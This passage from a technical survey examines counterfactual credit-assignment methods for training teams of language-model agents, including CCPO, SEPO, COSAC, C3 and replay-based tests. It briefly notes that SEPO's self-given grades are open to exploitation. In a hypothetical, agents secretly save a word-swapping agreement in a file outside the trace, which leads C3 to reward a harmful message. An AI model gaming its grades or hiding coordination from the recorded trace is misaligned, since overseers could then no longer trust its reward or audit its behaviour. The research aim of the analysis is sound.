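CCPO subtracts μ from Δ, divides by σ, and applies tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. It then subtracts the average over the four runs on the same problem and divides by their standard deviation. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training algorithm in the main experiments, applies this last step to ordinary rewards too.

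The last step undoes much of the comparison with the lone Solver, as two invented sets of four runs show:

| Team scores | Solo scores | Credits Δ | CCPO's final advantages | Advantages from the shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, +1, 0, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

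In the first row, the Solver needs no help, and three of the Thinker's texts correctly get zero credit. Normalisation turns those zeros into positive advantages, the same ones a shared reward would give. This happens because the Solver's solo success rate does not depend on what the Thinker writes, so subtracting the average for the problem cancels it. In the second row, the solo scores vary by chance, and CCPO carries that random variation into the Thinker's credit. The tanh step changes neither row, because it can affect the outcome only when one problem produces all three values of Δ.

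This doesn't make the Thinker's expected gradient much worse. A text that makes no difference already gets zero credit on average under a shared reward, and a baseline can't change that average. But the normalised signal doesn't single out free-riding as the raw credits do. The proof of no bias also requires any normalising terms to be independent of the text being judged, and a standard deviation that includes that text's own reward depends on it.

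### SEPO

The companion method, SEPO (Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization), replaces the counterfactual with grades that each agent gives itself and its teammate on a fixed scale. SEPO combines the two grades each agent receives and converts the results into shares that add up to one. It then subtracts from each share the agent's average share over the runs on the same problem. If the difference is *b*, the agent's reward is 1 + 0.2*b* for a right answer and −1 − 0.2*b* for a wrong one. A larger share therefore increases both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

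Li and colleagues keep the adjustment small so that the checker's result dominates the reward. However, if the training algorithm standardises rewards within a problem and all four answers are right, subtracting the mean removes the 1 that each answer earned for being correct. Rewards of 1.04, 0.96, 1.04 and 0.96 then become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the grades the agents give each other determine the whole update. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these grades can be noisy or open to exploitation.

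### Results by model and test

Li and colleagues trained the pairs on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on MATH500, which has 500 similar problems, and on four other sets. Some experiments used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies its limit on updates to whole texts instead of single tokens. The table shows the accuracy with CCPO minus the accuracy with the shared reward, in percentage points. The last row is for a team of two different models.

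| Model and algorithm | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | +1.0 | – | +15.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +1.6 | – | +10.0 | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +2.2 | −3.3 | −12.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B base, GRPO | +1.4 | −6.7 | +10.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSPO | +1.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSPO | −2.6 | 0 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
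| Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSPO | −0.2 | +3.3 | +7.5 | −0.8 | +2.2 |

CCPO did better in 20 of the 33 comparisons, worse in 10 and the same in 3. The large swings on AMC23 mean little, because that set has only 40 problems and a 10-point change is four of them. The most consistent result is on MATH500 with GRPO, where all four models improved, by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. That is mildly encouraging, but each figure comes from a single training run, so any one of these gains could be luck. With GSPO, one of three teams gained on MATH500, and Olmo 3 lost 2.6 points.

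SEPO beat the shared reward in 6 of its 15 comparisons, tied in 6 and lost in 3. With Olmo 3, both scored 87.0 per cent on MATH500. CCPO also needs the additional Solver runs, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward teams the same amount of computation.

The CCPO paper tested whether the Solver was using the Thinker's text by removing that text from three trained teams. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent for the smallest model, from 53.4 to 52.0 for Llama and from 77.6 to 76.0 for the larger Qwen2.5, so these Solvers evidently use the text. But as with ATOC's silenced agents, a Solver trained alone might have scored closer to the full team, and the experiments did not include one.

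### Removal changes what later agents read

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing a message puts later agents in a situation the working team would rarely or never produce. Their proposition compares what a later agent reads when the message is present with what it reads when a null message takes its place. Write *P* for the first probability distribution, *P*₀ for the second, and π(∅) for the probability that the sender would have chosen the null message itself. If the later agent's prompt quotes the message word for word, then

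TV(*P*, *P*₀) ≥ 1 − π(∅)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. A language model almost never writes an empty message unprompted, so the distance is close to 1.

The second part limits how much this matters for the reward. If *V* is the expected return given what the later agent reads, then

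|E[*V*] under *P* − E[*V*] under *P*₀| ≤ (max *V* − min *V*) · TV(*P*, *P*₀)

Chen and colleagues call the difference on the left the ablation bias. Extra rollouts make the estimate of each expectation more precise but don't reduce the difference between them.

The speaker at the two doors is silent with probability 0.2, so the distance is 0.8. The listener's expected return ranges from 2 to 10, so the limit on the bias is (10 − 2) × 0.8 = 6.4. The actual bias is only 6.8 − 6 = 0.8, and each message's credit against silence exceeds its COMA advantage by the same amount.

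This is a bias only if COMA's advantage is the right target. Credit against silence exactly measures a different quantity, which is how much the message adds compared with sending nothing. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes more generally that a credit has no definite meaning until its author states the reference action, and that different references define different quantities.

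In the simplest case, the offset doesn't harm training. Chen and colleagues note that it is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that moment, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. It also doesn't change the expected plain policy gradient, because switching between valid baselines never does.

The offset does matter if a method treats zero as a threshold. Silence gets a credit of 0 from removal but −0.8 from COMA, so a rule that discards negative credits, like the one in SHARP's planner reward, would treat the two differently. Offsets also differ between agents and between problems, which distorts any comparison or pooled average of their credits. CCPO pools credits this way in its running mean and standard deviation, but its final step subtracts the average for each problem, which removes the offset unless the tanh step has distorted it. The criticism therefore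 applies more to ranking agents by removal than to CCPO's update for the Thinker.

### Measuring the offset

Chen and colleagues measured the offset in a team of three copies of Qwen3 4B, in which a Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor works out a solution and a Verifier gives the final answer. For each of 150 problems from MATH500, they sampled four plans and ran the Actor and Verifier four times on each plan. They then compared the average score with the score the Actor and Verifier got without a plan.

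They divided the problems in half by influence, which measures how much the final answer depends on which plan the Actor and Verifier read. They then split the high-influence half by whether the four plans had different average scores.

| Group of problems | Number | Mean bias | Problems with exactly zero bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence, plans differ in value | 52 | +0.02 | 3 |
| High influence, plans equal in value | 23 | −0.01 | 22 |

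The mean bias is close to zero in both groups, so removing the plan helped about as much as it hurt. The mean absolute bias, which ignores the sign, was 0.20 for the 52 problems in the first group and 0.135 for the other 98. This difference comes mostly from the 23 problems with almost no bias, nearly all of which the team either always solved or always failed. In the low-influence half, the mean absolute bias was 0.172, not far below the first group's 0.20.

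Some of the absolute bias must be sampling noise. If a plan made no difference and the team succeeded half the time, the success rates of 16 runs with a plan and 16 without would still differ by 0.14 on average. With only 4 runs without a plan, the average difference would be 0.22. The proposition is sound, but this test gives only weak evidence that the offset is large on individual problems, and it shows almost no offset on average.

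The choice of null message made no detectable difference here, whether the plan was deleted or replaced with a fixed placeholder (*p* = 0.92). This is reassuring for text, since a language model has seen many prompts without a plan, whereas MUTE's agents had never received an empty message before pruning began.

A more practical limitation is that removing an agent takes more computation in longer chains. In a pair, removing the Thinker requires one more answer from the Solver. In a longer team, every agent after the missing one has to run again, and so does the checker. Chen and colleagues' C3 also reruns the later agents, but it replaces the message instead of removing it. Two other 2026 methods avoid the additional scoring.

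### COSAC: a fitted reward in place of more scoring

COSAC, from Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, is for teams that act in a fixed order. After a batch of ordinary runs, it fits a simple model of the team's reward:

*f*(*a*) = φ₁(*a*₁) + φ₂(*a*₂) + … + φ_K(*a*_K)

Each φ is the estimated contribution of one agent's action. The fit uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. To judge agent *k*, COSAC keeps everything up to and including agent *k*'s action and lets the later agents continue several times. It does the same with a fresh action from agent *k* and scores all the continuations with *f*. It then subtracts the average score for the fresh action from the average for the original. The agents have to write more text, but this doesn't require running the real checker again.

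In the two-door example, the regression could learn that the listener's choice of the left door adds 10, the right door adds 2, and the speaker's words add nothing directly. The continuations would then give the speaker the same credits as COMA, calculated from the listener's behaviour, much as in MACC.

The bias comes from errors in *f*, and it grows when an agent's choice strongly changes what later agents do. A sum fails if messages are useful only together, like the two halves of the safe code. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game that pays +1 if two agents pick numbers that are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise. Adding a term for every pair of actions cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. But the number of these terms grows quickly, and free text has no natural list of actions. For a coding team, COSAC grouped messages by the similarity of their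 numerical representations, and its reward model treated all messages in a group as the same action.

In artificial tasks with known credits, COSAC's squared error with 16 agents was one thirtieth that of MA-GRPO, a version of GRPO that gives every agent the shared reward. But with 2 agents, MA-GRPO learned slightly better. The language-model tests were small. On ten science questions, four-agent teams rewarded for agreeing on the right answer averaged 0.72 over training with COSAC and 0.66 with MA-GRPO.

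On ten coding tasks, the averages were 0.95 and 0.87 (*p* = 0.051), but one task produced 81 per cent of the difference. COSAC won four tasks, tied two and lost four, so its higher average reflects that one task more than a general advantage. The two methods finished with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC may speed up learning without making the final team any better.

### Marginal contributions when a router chooses

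*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which every agent proposes an answer, a router picks one, and only the chosen answer gets a score. Removing an agent from such a team doesn't require generating new text, because the other proposals already exist and the router's probabilities are easy to recompute.

Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2. Removing agent 1 lowers the team's expected reward by 0.8 if only agent 1 is right, but has no effect if both are right. Rewarding only the chosen agent would give agent 1 an average of 0.8 in both cases, which would train it to get chosen even over an equally good teammate.

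Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish removal from retention, which averages over what the missing agents would usually do, as COMA does. They prove that retention credits leave the team's expected gradient unchanged, no matter which teammates' outputs the comparison holds fixed. For removal, the guarantee holds only when comparing the full team with the team without the agent being judged. The Shapley value also compares smaller teams with each other, and it rewarded a duplicate of the safe code because those teams never act.

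They also split the variance of an agent's update into three parts:

variance = irreducible part + E[ω(β − *b*\*)²] + E[ωζ²]

Here ω is the squared length of the score, β is the baseline, *b*\* is the best baseline, and ζ is the noise in the estimated credit. Removing an agent helps if the resulting baseline is close to *b*\*, but a noisy estimate, such as the one from CCPO's single solo run, can cancel the benefit.

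The router creates a similar problem, because the team sees only the score of the answer the router chooses. One estimator predicts the score of every answer and corrects a prediction when the router chooses that answer, dividing the correction by the probability of the choice. In tests on school maths problems with three Llama 3.2 3B agents, the exact removal credit had 0.26 times the noise of the shared reward early in training and 0.48 times later. The estimated credit had 1.9 times the noise of the shared reward early on and 15.4 times later, when the router had become confident and some of the probabilities were tiny.

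A hybrid that drops the division from the baseline reduced the noise to 0.66 and 0.80 times that of the shared reward. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged but no longer estimates the agent's contribution. This reduction also depends on using the plain update. With GRPO's standardisation, the hybrid was 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward.

Reducing noise did not help the three-agent teams. Their accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid and 3.4 with the estimated removal credit, compared with 4.6 with the shared reward. With nine agents, the shared reward contains more noise from teammates, and agents trained on a removal credit beat matched agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward lost more than 5 points of accuracy, compared with none of those trained on a removal credit.

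The router in the nine-agent test chose agents at random, so the division caused no problems. Random choice also meant that no agent could take selections from another, so rewarding only the chosen agent was unbiased. The removal credit beat that simpler rule in 21 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.071).

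## C3: replacing a message and running the team again

C3 tests a different message by putting it in place of the original, running the later agents to the end of the task and comparing the rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that this is easy with teams of language models. Returning a conversation to an earlier point may require only its text, whereas a StarCraft battle can't be returned to an arbitrary moment.

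C3 always replaces a message with another that the same agent might have written. In the October 2026 version of the paper, it leaves out a sample when it computes a baseline, but it never removes a message or an agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), however, describes C3 as replacing or removing messages, and Zhang's survey groups it with CCPO as leave-one-out analysis of agents' turns.

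### When the text is enough

A trace is the record of a run, including the task, the messages, any tool results and the order in which agents acted. A decision point occurs each time an agent reads part of the trace and writes a message. C3 resets the run to a decision point by keeping the trace up to that point and discarding the rest.

The reset is exact if the trace contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues state this as a condition on every message *a* that C3 might insert:

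P(later messages and reward | insert *a*, trace so far) = P(later messages and reward | insert *a*, complete state)

The two sides are probability distributions, so the second run only has to be a fair sample of what could have followed, and its wording can differ from the first run's.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the condition holds by design because a program builds every prompt from the task, the earlier messages and fixed templates. For teams with tools or memory, the traces must also include the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of tool calls, the contents of any lasting memory, and each decision about which agent acts next. If a component is random, such as a search tool whose results vary, C3 can resample its output, which adds variance but no bias. The guarantee fails if anything else influences the rest of the run.

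### The algorithm

C3 first freezes a copy of the current policy and uses it for all the runs in one round of training. At each decision point it samples *n* alternative messages from that copy, runs the later agents *c* times after each one, and averages the rewards. The credit for alternative *j* is

*A*ⱼ = *Q̂*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ

Here *Q̂*ⱼ is the average reward after alternative *j*, and *b*ⱼ, the leave-one-out sample baseline, is the average reward over all the rollouts of the other alternatives. If all *n* alternatives have the same number of rollouts, the credit is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the difference between *Q̂*ⱼ and the average of the whole group, so the credits rank the alternatives in the same order as their average rewards.

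In the main experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan for a maths problem and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and then four solutions to each plan. A checker gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. With invented scores, the credits look like this:

| Plan | Scores of its four solutions | Credit for the plan | Credit for a right solution | Credit for a wrong solution |
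|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.5 | +0.33 | −1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.33 |

The eight solutions are the rollouts used to estimate the value of each plan, and solutions to the same plan also serve as alternatives to one another. The Actor gets the most credit for solving the problem despite plan B, while plan B itself gets negative credit. A shared score would have reinforced plan B along with its one successful solution.

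C3 then assigns each message's credit to every token in it and updates the policy with PPO. One round in the main setting produces 1,280 messages, enough for five updates of 256 messages each. The policy has already changed by the second update, and because of PPO's adjustments for this, the policy gradient may not be exactly unbiased even if the credits are.

### Why the credits are unbiased

The proof takes two steps. First, every rollout after message *a*ⱼ is a fair draw of what the team would have earned, so on average *Q̂*ⱼ equals the message's Q-value. Second, the other alternatives are independent draws from the same policy, so on average the baseline equals the policy average *V*:

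E[*A*ⱼ | *a*ⱼ] = *Q*(*a*ⱼ) − Σₐ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*ⱼ) − *V*

At the two doors, *V* is 6.8, so C3's credits equal, on average, the advantages COMA would compute with an accurate critic, but C3 doesn't have to train a critic.

The proof has four conditions. The first is that the trace is the complete state, and the second is that the alternatives are independent draws from the policy. Rejecting duplicates to save computation would violate the second condition. The alternative to "left" would then always be "right" or silence, and the baseline for "left" would average 3.6 instead of 6.8. Other messages would have different baselines, so the baseline would depend on the message being judged.

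The third condition is that the number of rollouts doesn't depend on their results. For example, suppose a message leads to success half the time, and C3 gives it a second rollout only if the first one fails. Half the time the average reward would be 1, a quarter of the time it would be 0.5, and otherwise it would be 0, for a mean of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

Finally, Chen and colleagues assume that rollouts of different alternatives are independent. This assumption matters for the noise, but it isn't necessary for the two averages in the proof, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values even when the two quantities are correlated.

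### The noise law

Let σ² be the variance of the reward among rollouts of the same message, and assume it is equal for all the alternatives. The average of *c* rollouts has variance σ²/*c*, and the baseline, which averages (*n* − 1)*c* other rollouts, has variance σ²/((*n* − 1)*c*). The two are independent, so their variances add. With *B* = *nc* rollouts at the decision point, this gives

variance = σ²/*c* + σ²/((*n* − 1)*c*) = σ²*n*² / (*B*(*n* − 1))

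With 16 rollouts, the variance is σ²/4 for two alternatives and σ²/3 for four. It keeps rising as *n* grows, because each alternative gets fewer rollouts. Under this law, two alternatives would therefore always give the lowest variance.

Two alternatives need not give the best ranking, though. They allow only one comparison, and they may both be poor. The law also treats the sampled messages as given, so it leaves out the luck of which messages end up in the baseline. If *S* is the variance of the messages' true values, this luck adds *S*/(*n* − 1) to the variance of a credit. Chen and colleagues' measurements on the two-agent team imply a σ² of about 0.092 and an *S* of 0.077. For 16 rollouts, these figures give:

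| Alternatives | Rollouts of each | Noise law | Noise from rollouts | Noise including choice of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | σ²/4 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 4 | σ²/3 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 2 | 4σ²/7 | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| 16 | 1 | 16σ²/15 | 0.098 | 0.103 |

Sampling four alternatives is the best of these choices once the noise from sampling them is included. For the last agent in a team, this is the only source of noise, because the checker always gives the same text the same score. σ² is therefore zero, and repeated rollouts would be pointless.

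Chen and colleagues compared the law's predictions with the variance they observed on six workflows with two to ten decision points each. The observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the prediction. The match is reassuring but not surprising, because the law is simple arithmetic and they estimated σ² from the same rollouts. It mainly shows that the rollouts behaved like independent draws.

The number of agents does not appear in the law, but assigning credit still takes more computation in a longer chain. Eight rollouts spread over five decision points leave fewer than two alternatives at each, so there is nothing to compare. Keeping four alternatives at every point of a ten-agent chain, with four rollouts for each alternative, would take 760 messages per problem, compared with 10 for an ordinary run, because each rollout from an early point has to regenerate most of the chain.

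### Lost signal in longer chains

Low noise is useful only if the alternatives differ in value. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives at the opening decision point of each workflow and ran each one four times, using the language model Qwen3 4B without further training. They split the rollouts in half, ranked the alternatives using each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. The table gives this correlation as the reliability, along with the variance of the alternatives' true values (the signal) and the variance of a four-rollout average (the noise).

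| Workflow | Decision points | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

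Each half averages only two rollouts, so its noise is twice the figure in the table. If *N* is that figure, the expected reliability is *S*/(*S* + 2*N*), which matches every observed value to within 0.04.

The formula also shows that reliability falls mainly because the signal is weaker. A two-agent chain would have a reliability of 0.44 with the ten-agent chain's noise, but 0.06 with its signal. The ten-agent chain opens with a Reader that restates the problem, and one correct restatement is about as good as another. For two separate estimates of the Reader's credit to agree at 0.5, each would need roughly 65 rollouts per alternative.

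The number of decision points can't fully explain the differences in reliability. Two agents taking two turns each have more decision points than the three-agent chain but nearly three times its reliability. The three-agent chain adds a Verifier that can correct a bad solution, so the quality of the opening plan may matter less. None of these figures measures credit at later points in a chain, where an agent's choices may matter more.

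The reliability figures also leave out decision points where either half gave all the alternatives the same score. This removed 174 of the 500 points for the two-agent chain and 337 for the two agents with two turns each. The averages therefore exclude problems the team always solved or always failed.

### Giving alternatives the same luck

Rollouts of different alternative messages normally have different random events. In the two-door example, suppose the second pair of agents randomly adds 20 to the return or subtracts 20 from it after the speaker has spoken. A rollout of "left" may get +20 and a rollout of "right" −20, so the measured difference between them would be off by 40. If both rollouts had the same random event, the 20s would cancel.

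*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel et al., 2026) applies this idea to a single language model that searches for information. A model can choose each token by adding random numbers to its scores for the possible tokens and taking the highest total. The paper's method, TWICE, saves the random numbers from the original run and reuses them after the changed decision. It indexes them by turn and line, so later turns still use their original numbers when the replacement is longer or shorter.

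Sharing random numbers leaves the credit unbiased because each run, taken on its own, is still sampled from the policy. It multiplies the variance of the difference between two outcomes by 1 − ρ, where ρ is their correlation. The same factor would apply to C3's noise law if every pair of alternatives had this correlation. With four alternatives, four rollouts each and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the credit would be σ²/6 instead of σ²/3.

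On search tasks, TWICE gave credit of the wrong sign 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for independent reruns. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with TWICE answered an average of 42.7 per cent of questions correctly across seven question-answering tests, compared with 40.3 per cent for independent reruns with the same number of generated tokens and 37.4 per cent for GRPO without reruns. The experiments involved only one agent, so the benefit for a team is untested. It would shrink if a changed message made the later agents act completely differently, because the same random numbers would no longer produce similar events.

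### Running compared with predicting

COMA, MACC and MUTE all use critics to estimate what the team would have earned. To compare that approach with C3, Chen and colleagues trained a critic to score each of the Reasoner's plans from its text. They trained it on 400 decision points and tested it on another 100, using the average of 16 new rollouts per plan as the reference.

C3 used four rollouts per plan, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. A second set of 16 rollouts had a correlation of 0.73 with the first set, which served as the reference, so C3 matched the reference almost as well as a much larger sample did. The 0.73 is a useful but not strict ceiling, because the second set is also noisy and an estimator that knew the plans' true values would have a higher correlation with the reference.

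C3 clearly outperformed this critic, but the critic was a weak baseline. It was a small text encoder trained on 1,600 plans, and it had to predict from a plan's wording whether another model could turn the plan into a correct solution. Doubling and quadrupling the number of training rollouts did not close the gap, though a much larger critic might still do better. A critic also needs no rollouts at a new decision point, whereas C3 used 16 at each one.

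Two 16-rollout references agree at only 0.73, and this ceiling is lower than the roughly 0.93 implied by the signal and noise measured on the two-agent chain. Part of the reason may be that larger samples rank nearly equal plans that smaller samples often score as ties, and including these close comparisons lowers the average. Whatever the reason, extra rollouts seem to improve rankings more slowly than the variance figures suggest.

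### Training results and token costs

Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner and Actor with C3, MAPPO and MAGRPO. MAPPO uses a centralised critic to assign credit. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit, based on how the run's score compares with those of other runs on the same problem. All three methods had eight rollouts per problem.

The main setting limited each message to 512 tokens and used five training runs per method. A second setting raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and used one run per method. The table gives accuracy in percentages. The average covers MATH500 and three other sets of maths problems, and the last column is for the 2,048-token limit.

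| Method | MATH500, 512 tokens | MATH500, 2,048 tokens | Average, 2,048 tokens | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 64.2 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 64.0 | 213.6 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 120.0 |

With the short limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points on MATH500, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.5 to 9.1. The differences on the other three tests were too small to rule out chance. Scores on two of those tests were close to the maximum, and the third had only 30 problems.

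With the longer limit, C3's lead over MAGRPO on MATH500 fell to 0.5 points, and the untrained team scored 88.5 per cent, more than the trained C3 team had scored with 512 tokens. Training under the short limit therefore probably taught the agents to finish in time as well as to solve problems. C3 may have taught this better, but the scaling of advantages could also have contributed. MAPPO divided each message's advantage by the message's length and C3 did not, which changes how strongly training discourages long, unsuccessful answers.

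More than half of C3's gain in average score at the longer limit came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The experimenters evaluated each model five times, but these repeats don't measure variation between training runs. MAGRPO's figures come from a checkpoint at step 250, because its training later collapsed and the final model scored 1.9 per cent on MATH500. A single run is not enough to tell how often MAGRPO would collapse or whether C3 would always avoid it.

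C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO. This matches the reduction in messages, since two plans with four solutions each make ten messages, while eight separate runs make sixteen. The saving comes from using each plan for four solutions, which another method could also do. However, the Reasoner tries only two plans per problem instead of eight. The experiments did not include a version with the same tree of runs but a shared score, which would have separated the effect of the tree from that of the credit.

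In a three-agent team, C3 again had the best accuracy on MATH500 and used 32 per cent fewer tokens than MAPPO. Neither comparison included CCPO, so they don't show whether replacing a message trains a team better than removing one.

Running counterfactuals has also improved training on tasks that involve more than text. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a method that copies a programming agent's working environment and tries another action from the same point. With equal computing time, agents trained this way solved 36.2 per cent of 500 programming tasks, compared with 33.3 per cent for GRPO. Using the copies only to pick better runs for GRPO training gave 34.4 per cent, so the counterfactual credit seems to have helped beyond finding good examples.

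### What a reset can miss

Suppose the speaker and listener have agreed to swap the words "left" and "right" and have saved the agreement in a file that the trace doesn't mention. In the original run, "left" sends the listener to the right-hand door, which gives a reward of 2. If a reset restores the conversation but not the file, the listener takes the word literally and opens the left-hand door, which gives a reward of 10. C3 would then reward the harmful message, and extra rollouts would make its estimate more precise without correcting the error. Zhang's survey proves a related result for recorded runs. If a hidden factor influences both an agent's choice and the outcome, the text alone may not be enough to tell even whether the choice helped or hurt.

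*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists conditions for replaying a team's run from its record. The code and settings must stay the same, the system's internal steps must be deterministic, and the record must include every outside influence, including the order in which agents took their turns. The replay program must also check that each recorded result matches the request that produced it. C3 needs only a fair draw after the replaced message, so the steps there don't have to be deterministic, but the replay must match the record up to that point.

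Real environments often come close to meeting these conditions. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted programming agents partway through their tasks by opening a fresh copy of the software and repeating every earlier command. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99 per cent returned the same success or error code as the first time. This is a fairly weak check, because a repeated command can return the same code but leave different files behind.

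In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found such hidden differences when they replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they restored the recorded settings, only 42 replays passed their checks, but 68 passed when they also reset the random-number generator before each step. In four cases, the stored data differed even though the printed output and test results matched.

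Gonuguntla's main experiment shows why C3 has to run the later agents again instead of reusing what they said. After a different model took over early in a task, only 3 to 8 per cent of the recorded later steps still applied. Even when the original model continued with deterministic sampling, over 90 per cent of runs took a different course on one serving setup, and about half did on another.

Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic explain some of this behaviour. They depend on which other requests the computer processes at the same time and on whether it reads a text all at once or generates it token by token. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured their effect on the credit for single tokens in solutions to school maths problems. One set of reruns continued from the model's saved internal state, a second repeated the first, and a third gave the model the same text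 as a new prompt.

In the main test, the sign of the credit changed in 34 per cent of cases when the model reread the text and in 15 per cent when the saved state was used twice. Most of these changes were to or from zero. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in only 4 and 1 per cent of cases, respectively. The errors averaged close to zero, so they should do little harm to training that pools many credits, but they matter more to anyone picking out individual tokens as important. Software that performs the arithmetic in a fixed order removed all the differences.

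Matteson names C3 among the methods that assume text restores the state exactly. This assumption is less of a problem for C3 than for methods that reset in the middle of a message, because C3 resets only between messages, where the next agent has to read its prompt from the beginning even in an ordinary run. Rounding still adds some randomness, but it affects all the alternatives in the same way, so it should act mainly as extra noise.

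### How far to trust a measured reference

Even with a perfect reset, the reference credits that researchers use to judge other credits contain sampling noise. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) tested how closely such reference credits match when they are measured twice. Zhang used 172 decisions by a language model in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. For each decision, Zhang ran the chosen action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated everything with new random numbers, for 27,520 rollouts in total. The credit was the chosen action's success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives.

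The two sets of credits had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. Increasing the first set from 1 to 16 rollouts per action raised the ordinary correlation from 0.24 but raised the rank correlation by less than a tenth. Only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero. A few decisions with large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the order of the many small effects is mostly noise.

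This does not contradict the rank correlation of 0.73 between C3's references. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages at the same decision point, which is the only ranking C3's training needs. Haiyue Zhang ranked decisions from many tasks by how much each one mattered. Finding the most important message in a long run means comparing decisions within that run, and there Haiyue Zhang's two sets of credits agreed better. Their median rank correlation was 0.60 over four decisions per run, though only 29 of the 43 runs had enough variation to rank. In ALFWorld, 16 rollouts per action therefore gave a rough ranking of decisions within a run but a poor one across tasks.

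## Replay tests of whether a message helped

Counterfactuals can also measure the effects of messages in a trained team, without further training. The tester takes a recorded run, changes one message, reruns the recipient and compares the results.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

A message can describe the speaker's situation accurately and still have no effect on the listener. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than an all-zero message would.

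In one experiment, pairs of agents trained on games in which each player picked an action and got its own payoff. The payoffs changed at random every round, both players could see them, and each sent the other a message before acting. In games with four actions per player, the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was 0.51, compared with 0.01 for random messages.

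This score does not by itself show communication, because it was still 0.49 when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before the other player read it, throughout training. The same network layers fed both the action and the message, so a message reflected the planned action by accident. Even an untrained message output scored 0.43, while giving messages a separate network cut the score to 0.12.

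Lowe and colleagues test whether an agent is listening by changing the message it receives and measuring how its action probabilities respond. Their measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), is the average of the influence reward that Jaques and colleagues used in training. CIC was within 2 per cent of its lowest possible value in 89 to 99.9 per cent of the games, depending on their size. The messages were redundant, because a network could predict the other player's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

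Lowe and colleagues warn that removing the channel from a trained team is a less reliable test, because the null messages that replace the real ones may be unfamiliar to the recipient. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that a channel also brings extra network capacity, which may help agents learn even if they never communicate through the channel.

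Like the influence reward, CIC doesn't show whether an effect is good, so the tester has to compare outcomes to find out whether a message helped. In the original two-door example, the obedient listener and a listener that always opens the opposite door both have a CIC of 0.53, but the team's expected return is 6.8 with the first and 5.2 with the second.

### Replaying an answer with one message missing

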